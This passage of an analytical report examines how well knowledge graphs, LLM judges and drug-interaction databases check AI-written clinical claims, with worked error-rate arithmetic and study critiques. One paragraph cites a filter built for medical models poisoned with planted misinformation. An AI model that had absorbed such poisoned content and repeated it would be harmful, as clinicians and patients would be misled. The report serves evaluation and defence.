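All three claims in the middle column are true, so a good graph supports them, and the checker cannot detect the error in the sentence. An extractor could try to keep the detail by making "daily methotrexate" the subject, but the UMLS may have no concept for that phrase, in which case FAITH would drop the claim.

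Even without such details, a path can join true facts into a false claim. Metformin treats type 2 diabetes, and type 2 diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye. If the graph has no direct relation between metformin and retinopathy, these two facts still form a path between them. Suppose a model writes, "Metformin causes diabetic retinopathy." One relation on the path matches the claim exactly. If "treats" has a similarity of 0.4 to "causes" and a $u$ of 0.5, and diabetes has a PageRank of 0.001, the claim scores 0.22. That is higher than the 0.15 for the true claim about haemoptysis when its direct relation was missing. Real values will differ, but the formula does not test whether the facts on the path imply the claim.

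Developers can build more detailed graphs. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes one covering dosing and safety for a single illness. A language model that used the graph made no unsupported factual statements in 78 answers. Without the graph, 11 answers to the same questions contained at least one. The result is encouraging, but somebody would have to collect and maintain the same detail for every condition a hospital treats.

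### Filtering harmful answers

Alber and colleagues (2025) built a filter that flags harmful medical content by comparing a model's output with biomedical knowledge graphs, described in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*). Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that the filter had a recall of 91.9 per cent and an F1 of 85.7 per cent. It therefore missed about one harmful passage in 12. The two figures imply a precision of about 80 per cent, so about one in five of its flags was a false alarm.

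In a hospital, a larger share of the filter's warnings would probably be false alarms. Alber and colleagues designed the filter for models that had learned planted misinformation, and most clinical text should contain fewer falsehoods. Assuming that half of the test passages were harmful, the filter flagged about 23 per cent of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if only one passage in 100 were harmful in daily use, about 96 per cent of the warnings would be false alarms. Clinicians would then have to look through far more harmless text for each real error.

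### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) built *VeriLLMed*, a tool that uses a knowledge graph to look for wrong steps in a model's diagnostic reasoning. They gave GPT-5-mini 530 diagnosis questions from MedQA and asked it to set out its reasoning as a chain of symptoms and diseases. The tool matches these to iBKH, a graph that combines 18 biomedical sources. It then finds the shortest paths in the graph from the symptoms in the question to the correct diagnosis, and a language model removes paths that are valid but irrelevant to the case.

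Comparing the model's chain with these paths reveals three types of error.

- In a missing error, the model leaves out a finding that leads to the correct diagnosis but not to the wrong one that it chose.
- In a relation error, it moves from one entity to another that the graph doesn't connect to it.
- In a branch error, it moves from an entity that leads to the correct diagnosis to one that doesn't.

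VeriLLMed can find missing and branch errors only if the correct diagnosis is known, so it is a tool for developers rather than a checker for notes about real patients.

VeriLLMed counts one entity as leading to another if a path of any length connects them, which is a looser test than FAITH's. Paths can also run in both directions between a disease and its symptoms, so the graph connects any two diseases that both cause fever. VeriLLMed therefore records no relation error when a model jumps from one of these diseases to the other without good reason.

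The test can also be too strict. In one part of the graph, pruritus, or itching, had the most relation errors. The model often linked itching to skin disease, while the reference paths led to autoimmune and other long-term conditions. A developer who tested the system concluded that the model relied too heavily on skin disease, which may be right for those questions. But itching is a common symptom of skin disease, so some of the "errors" may be true relations that the graph lacks. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or outdated relations can affect the results.

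The developer then added to the prompt a few examples of itching with a cause outside the skin, and accuracy rose from 81.5 to 85.5 per cent. In a similar exercise with fever, it rose to 84.3 per cent. Both gains were on the questions that had revealed the problem, so they don't show that the model would do better on new ones. The fever examples corrected all eight wrong answers that fitted the pattern, but the total gain was about 15 questions, so at least some of it came from other questions. Six AI researchers and students who hadn't helped to design VeriLLMed found it useful, but the study doesn't report that clinicians checked whether the errors were medically real.

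### Does the graph know anything the model doesn't?

A model can also consult a graph before it answers, which is one form of grounding. Tests of grounding are relevant to checkers because if the facts in a graph don't help a model answer correctly, checking its answers against those facts afterwards probably won't catch many errors.

*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on MedQA, with and without PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. In one version, the software added the graph's entries on the topic to the question. In another, GPT-4.1 wrote its own searches of the graph and corrected them if they failed. Neither made a significant difference for any model. The searches returned results 82 per cent of the time, and the facts were often correct, but the models evidently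 knew them already.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then made up drugs and diseases that no model could have learned about. On four-option questions, the models scored about 22 per cent without the graph, which is roughly chance, and almost 100 per cent with it. Both researchers work at samyama.ai, which makes the graph database in the study, so they had little reason to want the negative result on MedQA.

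New drugs fall between these extremes. For 13 drugs that American regulators approved in 2026, the models picked the right use about 84 per cent of the time without the graph, largely because drug names contain clues. The ending "-penem", for example, marks a type of antibiotic. The name pivekimab sunirine contains no clue to the rare blood cancer it treats, and the models identified its use only once in 12 attempts. A lookup in the graph gave the right answer. New drugs are also the most likely to be missing from an out-of-date reference.

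Newer models still answer questions about obscure facts better with the help of a knowledge graph. In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to SPOKE, a graph with about 45 million nodes. They asked the models which of five genes was associated with both of two diseases, and whether single statements about genes and diseases were true.

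| Questions | Model | Accuracy without the graph | Accuracy with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| Invented drugs and diseases | GPT-5.2 | 21.3% | 100% |
| Choosing one gene from five | GPT-5.5 | 75.2% | 90.2% |
| Choosing one gene from five | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 87.6% |
| True or false statements about genes | GPT-5.5 | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| True or false statements about genes | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.2% | 91.6% |

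The true-or-false questions are closest to what a checker does, but the graph didn't help with them. Both models already answered at least 90 per cent of them correctly, which left less room for improvement. On the multiple-choice questions, the graph also turned some right answers into wrong ones, about 6 per cent for each model. GPT-5.5 gained 60 correct answers and lost 14.

Other results fit the same pattern. *MedKGent* (2025) reports that a graph tracking changes in medical knowledge raised GPT-3.5-turbo's MedQA score by 8.4 percentage points, but that model is old and scored only 59.9 per cent without the graph. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, a graph alone did much worse than text search, and adding the graph to text search gained two points, which wasn't statistically significant.

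### Using another language model as the judge

Developers can use a second language model instead of the graph to check whether an answer is correct. It processes the whole sentence, so it can flag daily methotrexate as an error even though the drug does treat arthritis.

On narrow tasks, such judges agree well with physicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* covers 1,285 exchanges in which an AI assistant answered patients' questions about their operations at two Mayo Clinic sites. The judge put 93.1 per cent of them in the same category as the physicians did, but it accepted about one in ten of the answers the physicians considered wrong.

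How well a judge agrees with clinicians depends on what it assesses. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge and a senior ophthalmologist rated answers to eye questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness. Between the ophthalmologist and a junior colleague, it was 0.66 and 0.57, so the judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more than the colleague did on accuracy but less on completeness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges helped little.

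Disagreement among doctors limits what any of these figures can show. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 studies, finds that on complex reasoning, LLM judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Clinicians can also be wrong. The review *Artificial Authority* describes an automated judge that flagged drugs not used for asthma in an answer about asthma, an error that human reviewers had missed.

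It is hard to say whether a graph checker or a language model judges medical claims better. Zhou and colleagues found that FAITH matched clinicians' ratings more closely than FActScore and imapScore, two methods that use language models. But those methods date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since. FAITH's correlation of 0.696 also can't be compared directly with a kappa from another study that rated different answers.

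Graph checkers have the advantage that a reviewer can see which relations produced a score, but they still depend on language models. FAITH uses GPT-4o to extract the claims, and VeriLLMed uses a language model to match entities and decide which paths are relevant.

A language model judge may also share the mistakes of the model it is checking, because both learned from similar text. In one question from Bellucci and colleagues, the models had to choose the gene associated with both opiate dependence and a type of lung cancer. Without the graph, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both chose *RBFOX1*, which is often studied in addiction research, instead of the correct answer, *ADGRV1*. Either model would probably have approved the other's answer, whereas the graph contained the correct gene.

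## What should a checker conclude when the reference has no matching entry?

For many clinical claims, the reference contains no entry, but the checker still has to return a verdict. It should treat a missing entry as an error only if the reference is complete for that kind of claim. Otherwise, it should report "not covered" as a separate result. Many checkers don't do this. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, observes that people routinely interpret scores based on paths in a graph as if a missing path meant that a claim was false, and lists this among the field's open problems.

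### What each reading costs

Suppose a model's notes contain 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. The reference covers the same share of true and false claims, and the checker judges 95 per cent of the covered claims correctly. These numbers are illustrative, but the two coverage levels used below, 62.7 and 94.2 per cent, come from a test of two real knowledge graphs.

Call the number of claims $N$, the share that are false $e$, the coverage $c$ and the checker's accuracy on covered claims $a$. Under the closed-world reading, a false claim escapes only if the reference covers it and the checker gets it wrong. A true claim avoids a flag only if the reference covers it and the checker gets it right. The checker therefore flags

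$$Ne\,[1-c(1-a)] \ \text{false claims and}\ N(1-e)(1-ca)\ \text{true claims.}$$

Under the open-world reading, the checker flags a claim only if the reference covers it and the verdict is negative. It flags

$$Neca \ \text{false claims and}\ N(1-e)c(1-a)\ \text{true claims,}$$

and leaves $N(1-c)$ claims unverified.

| Reading | Coverage | False claims flagged (of 100) | True claims flagged (of 900) | Flags that are correct | Claims left unverified |
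|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | 62.7% | 97 | 364 | 21% | 0 |
| Closed-world | 94.2% | 95 | 95 | 50% | 0 |
| Open-world | 62.7% | 60 | 28 | 68% | 373 |
| Open-world | 94.2% | 89 | 42 | 68% | 58 |

With the closed-world reading, the broader reference removes about 270 false alarms. With the open-world reading, it catches about 30 more errors, but the share of flags that are correct stays the same because $c$ appears in both counts and cancels out.

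The closed-world reading catches nearly every error at both levels of coverage, but a checker that flagged everything would catch them all.

The readings are also more alike than they appear in the table. At 62.7 per cent coverage, the closed-world checker flags 461 claims, and the open-world checker divides the same claims into 88 flagged and 373 unverified. Of the claims the open-world checker flags, 68 per cent are false, compared with 10 per cent of those it leaves unverified, which is the same rate as in the notes as a whole. A pharmacist with time to review 88 claims would find about 60 errors among the open-world flags, but only about 18 in a random selection of the closed-world flags.

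The risk of the open-world reading is that nobody reviews the unverified claims, 37 of which are errors. If the software displays them like supported claims, clinicians can't tell that the checker had nothing to compare them with. FAITH's average score has this problem because it leaves out the claims that FAITH can't link to the UMLS.

Real references probably cover false claims less often than true ones, since no reference lists a drug that the model invented. Suppose overall coverage is still 62.7 per cent, but the reference covers only 30 per cent of the false claims. The open-world checker catches fewer than 30 of the 100 errors, and 70 of the 373 unverified claims are false. The closed-world checker's results hardly change, and 23 per cent of its flags are correct.

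If fewer claims were false, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, as with the filter for harmful answers. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, 16 per cent of the open-world flags would be correct at either level of coverage. At the lower level, about 2 per cent of the closed-world flags would be correct, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore them.

### When a missing entry does mean an error

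A checker can interpret a missing entry differently for different claims. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) surveys research on partial closed-world interpretations, under which a missing entry counts as false only in the parts of a reference known to be complete.

A checker can reject a code missing from the ICD-10-CM list in force, but it should return "not covered" for a treatment missing from a knowledge graph, because no graph has a complete list of what every drug treats.

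Developers often have a language model interpret search results, and the model then has to treat a missing entry as "no" or "unknown" depending on the source. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using invented records from fields such as finance, hospital access and software. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The right answer is "unknown" if the record may be incomplete and "no" if it is complete. In a mixed version, the prompt lists which kinds of entry are complete.

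Each of the 320 scenarios came in all three versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly, but in many scenarios the answer was the same in every version. In the 192 scenarios where the reading could change the answer, it got all three versions right only 77 per cent of the time. It did worst on the mixed version. When that version's prompt declared the relevant entries complete, the model answered correctly in only 62 per cent of cases, and its usual mistake was to answer "unknown". Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right, so the task is possible for language models.

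Some models made the opposite mistake when one source was complete and the other partial. In about 30 per cent of the relevant cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as proof that the claim was false. The questions came from templates and none involved real patients, so the percentages may not apply to clinical software. But hospitals know in advance which of their references are complete, so developers can write the rule for missing entries into the software instead of relying on a model to apply it.

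Instructions can make a language model stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave models claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash either to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it, or to reject one only if the evidence contradicted some part of it. Stricter instructions made the model reject more false claims, but also more true ones. Telling the model to list the parts of a claim before judging it moved the results further along the same trade-off curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also on that curve, without special instructions.

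The models also tended to check only the most prominent part of a claim. On the clinical trial texts, GPT-5.4 rejected 94 per cent of the false claims from an existing benchmark, where the error is usually obvious, such as a changed number. It rejected 89 per cent when the obvious part was correct and the error was in something less prominent, such as how two facts were related. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87 and 74 per cent respectively. A checker that gives a whole sentence one verdict could similarly accept it because the reference supports its main point, and overlook a detail that the reference doesn't cover.

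### Does a broader knowledge graph help?

The two levels of coverage in the arithmetic come from MedRAGChecker, a checker by Ji and colleagues that uses both text and a knowledge graph. Small medical language models answered questions using passages from PubMed, a database of medical research, and software split each answer into claims. A text checker made up of three small language models then decided whether the passages supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither.

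MedRAGChecker then looks for the claim's two entities in a graph. The narrower graph, DRKG, was built to find new uses for existing drugs and covered 62.7 per cent of entity pairs. The broader one, BioPortal, combines many ontologies, including SNOMED CT and RxNorm, and covered 94.2 per cent.

The measured hallucination rate was 29.2 per cent with the text checker alone. It rose to 34.2 per cent with DRKG and fell to 25.2 per cent with BioPortal. Ji and colleagues attribute the nine-point gap between the rates with the two graphs to differences in the graphs' coverage.

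All three versions checked the same answers, so the number of real errors didn't change. The "hallucination rate" is the share of claims that the checker labelled as contradicted, so a lower rate could mean either fewer false alarms or more missed errors. The text checker, which learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts, also matched them poorly on contradicted claims, with an F1 of 0.41.

Low coverage can cause false alarms. Ji and colleagues describe a true claim about ibuprofen's side effects in the gut that the checker marked as contradicted because the graph lacked that pair of entities. But the software also scored claims differently for the two graphs. For DRKG, it represented entities and relations as lists of numbers and used these to estimate how plausible a claim was, even if the graph had no such relation. For BioPortal, it gave a score of 0.9 for a direct relation, 0.8 for a link between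 matching terms in different ontologies, and 0.2 to 0.7 if the two entities shared broader concepts.

The BioPortal version also used a rule called selective gating, which the DRKG version didn't. The detailed results suggest that this rule mattered more than coverage. The published averages for text alone and for DRKG match the detailed results only if they include PMC-LLaMA-13B, a model that Ji and colleagues say they excluded from the main comparison because it produced so few usable claims. The last column below averages the results for the other three models.

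| Checker | Published hallucination rate | Average for the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Text and DRKG, no gating | 34.2% | 21.1% |
| Text and BioPortal, no gating | Not given | 20.4% |
| Text and BioPortal, with gating | 25.2% | 15.0% |

Without gating, the broader graph made almost no difference, even though its coverage was more than 30 points higher. The averages also combine very different results for individual models. DRKG halved the rate for Med-Qwen2-7B, from 20.7 to 10.4 per cent, but nearly doubled it for Meditron3-8B, from 14.6 to 27.3 per cent, and coverage alone can't explain both results.

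Coverage here means only that the software linked both entities to the graph. The links may be wrong, and the graph may have no relevant relation. Annotators who reviewed 100 claims linked to DRKG found that 78 per cent of the subjects and 76 per cent of the objects were linked to the right concept.

### Selective gating

Under the gating rule, the checker uses the graph's score only if the text score is above 0.7, meaning that the passages appear to support the claim, and the graph's score is below 0.3. In all other cases, including claims that it can't link to the graph, the text checker's verdict stands. The rule applied to 12.3 per cent of the linked claims.

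When the rule applies, the checker combines the two scores:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-\beta)\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $p$ is the text score, $s$ is the graph score, $P$ is the combined score and $\beta$ is the weight on the text. The logarithms make scores near 0 or 1 count for more than scores in the middle.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the rule with the false claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved passage doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, so the text checker gives the claim a score of 0.93. The graph's score is 0.05 and the combined score is 0.18, so the checker correctly rejects the claim. But the formula gives 0.18 only if $\beta$ is about 0.26. They recommend 0.7, which gives a combined score of 0.72, and the checker would then accept the dangerous claim.

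The rule also treats a low graph score as a conflict, even though the graph may only lack a relevant relation. For example, a true finding from a recent trial could get strong support from the text but a score near zero from an older graph. This combination triggers the rule, so the checker would still treat a gap in the graph as evidence against the claim.

It is also hard to see how gating lowered the average hallucination rate for the three main models from 19.9 to 15.0 per cent. The rule can only reduce a claim's support, so it shouldn't make the checker label fewer claims as contradicted than it would with text alone. The cause may be how the software turns the scores back into verdicts, which doesn't depend on what the graph contains.

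Ji and colleagues also tested the checker against human judgment on 86 claims whose verdict changed when the graph was added. They report that the annotators agreed with the combined checker 69.8 per cent of the time and with the text checker 63.4 per cent. These figures can't both describe claims on which the two checkers disagreed, because a human label can match at most one of two different verdicts, and the percentages add up to 133. Even if the gap is real, it amounts to five or six claims. The annotators, graduate students with biomedical training, also had to judge each claim from the retrieved passages alone, so they couldn't credit the graph for facts missing from the passages. Supplying such facts is the main reason for using a graph.

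The effect of the graph depended on the type of claim. When it changed the text checker's verdict, the change was a correction in 72 per cent of 47 cases about drug side effects, 68 per cent of 63 about drug treatments, and 51 per cent of 31 about links between genes and diseases. Among 58 claims about lifestyle and general guidelines, it made the verdict worse in 23 per cent, because the software found spurious links through broad concepts. The groups total 199 claims, more than twice the number in the human study, so it isn't clear who judged the rest. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that developers should choose which types of claim to check against a graph as well as which graph to use.

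### When the search returns only part of the list

A checker can also treat a claim as missing even though the reference contains it. This happens when the software gives the judging language model only some of the relevant entries, which it often does to keep the prompt short.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with PrimeKG in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*. They asked a language model 720 yes-or-no questions about whether something belonged on a list, such as the side effects of a particular drug. The model received at most 12 relations from the graph in one version and the full list in the other.

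| Measure | At most 12 relations | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the relation was in PrimeKG | 48.3% | 91.1% |
| Correct answers when it wasn't | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the two) | 0.718 | 0.913 |

When given the short list, the model answered "no" to more than half of the questions whose answer was "yes", apparently because it treated missing relations as false. Half of the drugs in PrimeKG have 43 or more side effects listed, and one has 338, so a list of 12 left out the right one in 78 per cent of the relevant questions. On side effects, the model did worse with the short list (0.642) than with no list (0.725).

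With the short list, the model would flag 465 of the 900 true claims in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, and about 17 per cent of its flags would be correct. With the full list, it would flag 80 true claims, and 53 per cent of its flags would be correct. A developer who saw only the first result might blame gaps in the graph, when the cause is a limit in the search software.

Du and colleagues also tried warning the model that the list might be incomplete. This raised balanced accuracy by 0.142 in one of the three families of questions and didn't help in the other two. Supplying full lists is therefore safer than adding a warning. However, the test took its right answers from PrimeKG, so the score of 0.913 measures how well the model could look things up in the graph, not how often the graph was right.

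The model made similar mistakes when it searched the graph itself. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.98 on one-step questions, such as whether a drug acts on a certain protein, but fell to 0.67 on two-step questions, such as whether a drug acts on a protein linked to a certain disease. It recognised only 34 per cent of the true two-step relations, often because it took a failed search to mean that the relation didn't exist. When the researchers gave it a fixed set of relations for the same questions, it answered "yes" 82 per cent of the time and rejected only 8 per cent of the false relations. The set always contained the right path, so having the relevant entries in the prompt wasn't enough.

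A complete list also passes on the graph's errors. Du and colleagues compared PrimeKG's contraindications, which are drugs that patients with a certain condition shouldn't take, with prescriptions from 183,950 hospital admissions. Prescribing consistently supported 649 of these entries and consistently went against 1,817. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug despite a valid warning, but some of the entries were wrong. For example, PrimeKG lists fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin, although fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that reaction. The model followed both groups of entries about equally.

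The patient's record may also be missing an entry. In 29.9 per cent of 28,582 intensive care stays, the patient was taking a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for a serious problem, such as failing kidneys, that appeared in the laboratory results but not in the diagnosis codes. One patient, an 83-year-old woman on the antibiotic vancomycin, had severe kidney impairment according to her blood tests, but no diagnosis code for it. A checker that read only her codes would find no reason for a warning. PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication for vancomycin, although doctors often give the drug to such patients and adjust the dose. A useful checker would warn about the dose, but it would need her laboratory results and a more detailed rule than PrimeKG has.

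### How lenient should a checker be?

For visit notes, the reference is the conversation between the doctor and the patient, and a checker that applies a strict closed-world reading rejects everything that neither of them said. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the medical dictation software company Augnito, tested this reading on notes that a language model had written from 100 transcripts. A second language model marked as a hallucination any claim that the transcript didn't directly state. It marked 35.2 per cent of the claims, while human annotators marked 10.4 per cent.

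If the annotators were right, at least 70 per cent of the judge's flags were false alarms. In many of them, the judge objected to ordinary medical wording. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and rejected lisinopril because the patient had called it Zestril, a brand name for the same drug.

The researchers then gave the judge new instructions and a knowledge base built from SNOMED CT, ICD-10 and lists of drug names. The judge could now accept synonyms, standard summary phrases and any "medically reasonable inference", and it had to search the whole record for support before rejecting a claim. The measured hallucination rate fell to 9.1 per cent. Since the instructions and the knowledge base changed together, the result doesn't show how much the terminologies contributed to the drop.

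The new rate is close to the human one, but the comparison covers only the averages. A judge could flag about as many claims as the annotators did, but different ones. To rule that out, the researchers would have to compare the verdicts claim by claim. They show the judge catching two fabrications, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the sample note they print.

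Several of the new rules could make the judge too lenient. One accepts "in no acute distress" as a standard phrase if the patient's vital signs are normal. The judge accepted the phrase in the sample note even though the transcript contains no vital signs, so the note could record an observation the doctor never made. The judge also accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist, because guidelines recommend it. The doctor hadn't mentioned a referral, but a colleague reading the note would reasonably assume the plan was the doctor's.

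Inferred diagnoses carry a similar risk. The patient had burning stomach pain and took ibuprofen every day, and the doctor ordered a test for ulcer-causing bacteria. The note lists "peptic ulcer disease" without a word such as "possible" or "suspected". The judge accepted the diagnosis because an ulcer was a reasonable inference, but the doctor was still investigating the cause. If the diagnosis is then coded in the chart, later checks against the chart will support it.

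Brand and generic names are also not always equivalent. Toprol-XL and Lopressor are both brands of the heart drug metoprolol, but patients usually take Toprol-XL, a long-acting form, once a day and Lopressor twice a day. A judge that treats both names as "metoprolol" could miss a switch from one to the other. The judge can also pick up errors from the terminologies, such as SNOMED CT's wrong relation between a dissection and an aneurysm.

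The sample note has other details that the printed transcript doesn't support. It gives the patient's age as 54, which may have come from his chart. It also records a "15 pack-year" smoking history, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs smoked per day, so the figure implies one pack a day. A lenient judge could easily accept this as a medical rewording of what the patient said. But American guidelines recommend yearly lung cancer screening for people his age who have at least 20 pack-years and stopped smoking within the past 15 years. This patient stopped about ten years ago, so if he smoked two packs a day, the note would wrongly suggest that he doesn't qualify.

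## How reliable are drug-interaction databases and other clinical rule bases?

Gaps matter most in rule bases, because a prescriber who sees no warning tends to assume that the order is safe. Commercial interaction databases disagree about most of the drug pairs they list, and hospitals switch off some of the rules they buy. In simulated tests, American hospitals' systems still give no warning for about a quarter of dangerous orders. If a checker contradicts a language model about a prescription, either could be wrong, and another database might well support the model.

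### What a rule contains

A drug-interaction rule has a trigger, a severity grade, an evidence grade and some advice. For example, the commercial database Micromedex has a rule for digoxin and amiodarone, two heart drugs. Amiodarone raises the amount of digoxin in the blood, which can poison the patient. The rule's trigger is a prescription for both drugs, the severity is "major", the evidence is "excellent" and the advice is to reduce the dose of digoxin.

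Micromedex grades the severity of drug interactions as "contraindicated", "major", "moderate" or "minor". According to *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*, patients should not take a "contraindicated" pair together, and a "major" interaction may be life-threatening or need medical treatment.

A contraindication rule links one drug to something about the patient, such as a diagnosis, an allergy, age or pregnancy. Rules based on a diagnosis often use a list of ICD-10 codes, so the warning appears only if somebody has entered one of those codes.

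Editors at a few companies write most of the rules that hospitals use. Wolters Kluwer publishes both Lexicomp and Medi-Span, and First Databank sells a competing product. Drugs.com is free and takes its information from several other publishers, including Micromedex, so agreement between Drugs.com and Micromedex is not always independent confirmation. PrimeKG, the public graph from earlier sections, also lists contraindications but does not grade them.

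The databases rate risk on different scales. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, a Swiss comparison, aligned four risk levels in one database with five in another and six in a third.

### How far do the databases agree?

In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 130 prescriptions through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. The patients attended a public hospital in the United Arab Emirates. Each took an anticoagulant (a blood thinner), and they took nine drugs on average in total. The researchers recorded every interacting pair, including pairs without the anticoagulant.

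Drugs.com, Lexicomp and Micromedex together listed 1,143 drug pairs. Only 107 of these (9.4 per cent) were in all three databases, and 799 (69.9 per cent) were in just one. Drugs.com had 598 pairs, Lexicomp 582 and Micromedex 414. Editors may deliberately leave out interactions that they consider trivial, but a checker can't distinguish these omissions from oversights, because the database returns nothing in either case.

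The databases also graded the 107 shared pairs differently. Micromedex listed 65 of them as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. All three gave the same grade to only 39. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters, was only 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for the advice. These pairs show the range:

| Drug pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbamazepine and rivaroxaban | Major, avoid | Major, avoid | Major, avoid |
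| Apixaban and clopidogrel | Major, monitor | Major, monitor | Major, monitor |
| Diclofenac and rivaroxaban | Major, monitor | Minor, monitor | Moderate, monitor |
| Amiodarone and clopidogrel | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |

Suppose a model drafts a plan to add the painkiller diclofenac for a patient on the blood thinner rivaroxaban. A checker that warns only about major interactions will flag the plan if it uses Micromedex and accept it if it uses Lexicomp, although both advise monitoring the patient. Severity ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a plan is wrong. All three databases rate apixaban with clopidogrel as a major interaction, but none advises against the combination.

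Some of the disagreement about advice comes from how Shareef and colleagues classified it. They sorted the databases' wording into five categories and put "therapy modification" in the same one as "avoid". For digoxin with amiodarone, Lexicomp advises "therapy modification" and the other two databases advise reducing the dose. These probably mean much the same thing, but they count as a disagreement. The figures for whether a pair is present don't have this problem, because a pair is either listed or not.

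Agreement between databases also depends on the drugs in the sample. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, from 2019, covered 1,285 pairs, of which Drugs.com listed 1,122 and Micromedex 724. This implies that both listed 561 pairs, or 44 per cent. The same calculation for the anticoagulant patients gives 18 per cent. Shareef and colleagues cite earlier studies with agreement between 5 and 44 per cent, so their own result is low but not unusual.

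Databases are even less reliable for herbal medicines. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a Vietnamese study, found 120 herb-drug interactions across four databases. Only two were in all four, and 104 were in just one. A checker that relies on one database will therefore be of little use to patients who take herbs and drugs together.

### Testing hospitals with dangerous orders

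A rule in a database doesn't guarantee that a prescriber will see a warning. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that rates hospital safety, runs a test to check whether warnings appear. Staff enter 10 to 14 fictitious patients into the hospital's real record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A prescriber then orders drugs for them, including many that would cause serious harm, and notes every warning. The score is the share of dangerous orders that produced the right warning or a block. The test also includes some harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these.

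In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) analysed ten years of results. Experts had based almost all the orders on real cases in which patients were injured or died.

| Type of order | Detected in 2009 | Detected in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and interacting drugs | 69.8% | 85.6% |
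| Advanced checks, such as age and laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drugs that are unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812 over this period, so the trend partly reflects a change in who took it. Participation is also voluntary, and Classen and colleagues expect that participating hospitals care more about safety than the rest. If so, the true national figures are worse.

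More recent scores average about 75 per cent. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* reports that about 88 per cent of nearly 3,000 hospitals met Leapfrog's standard in autumn 2024, "up from 65.6% in 2018". But 65.6 per cent was also the average score in 2018, so the article may be comparing the share of hospitals that pass with the share of errors a typical hospital detects. The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets the pass mark at 60 per cent of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can meet the standard while its system misses four in ten.

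Higher scores seem to go with fewer injuries. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point increase in the score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. Hospitals with better warnings may also be safer in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

### What local settings do to a rule base

A hospital's settings can matter more than the product it buys. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran one version of the Leapfrog test on Medi-Span with every warning switched on and compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used Medi-Span in 2018.

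| Type of order | Medi-Span, fully switched on | Average hospital using Medi-Span |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Two interacting drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| Wrong route, such as injection into the wrong place | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

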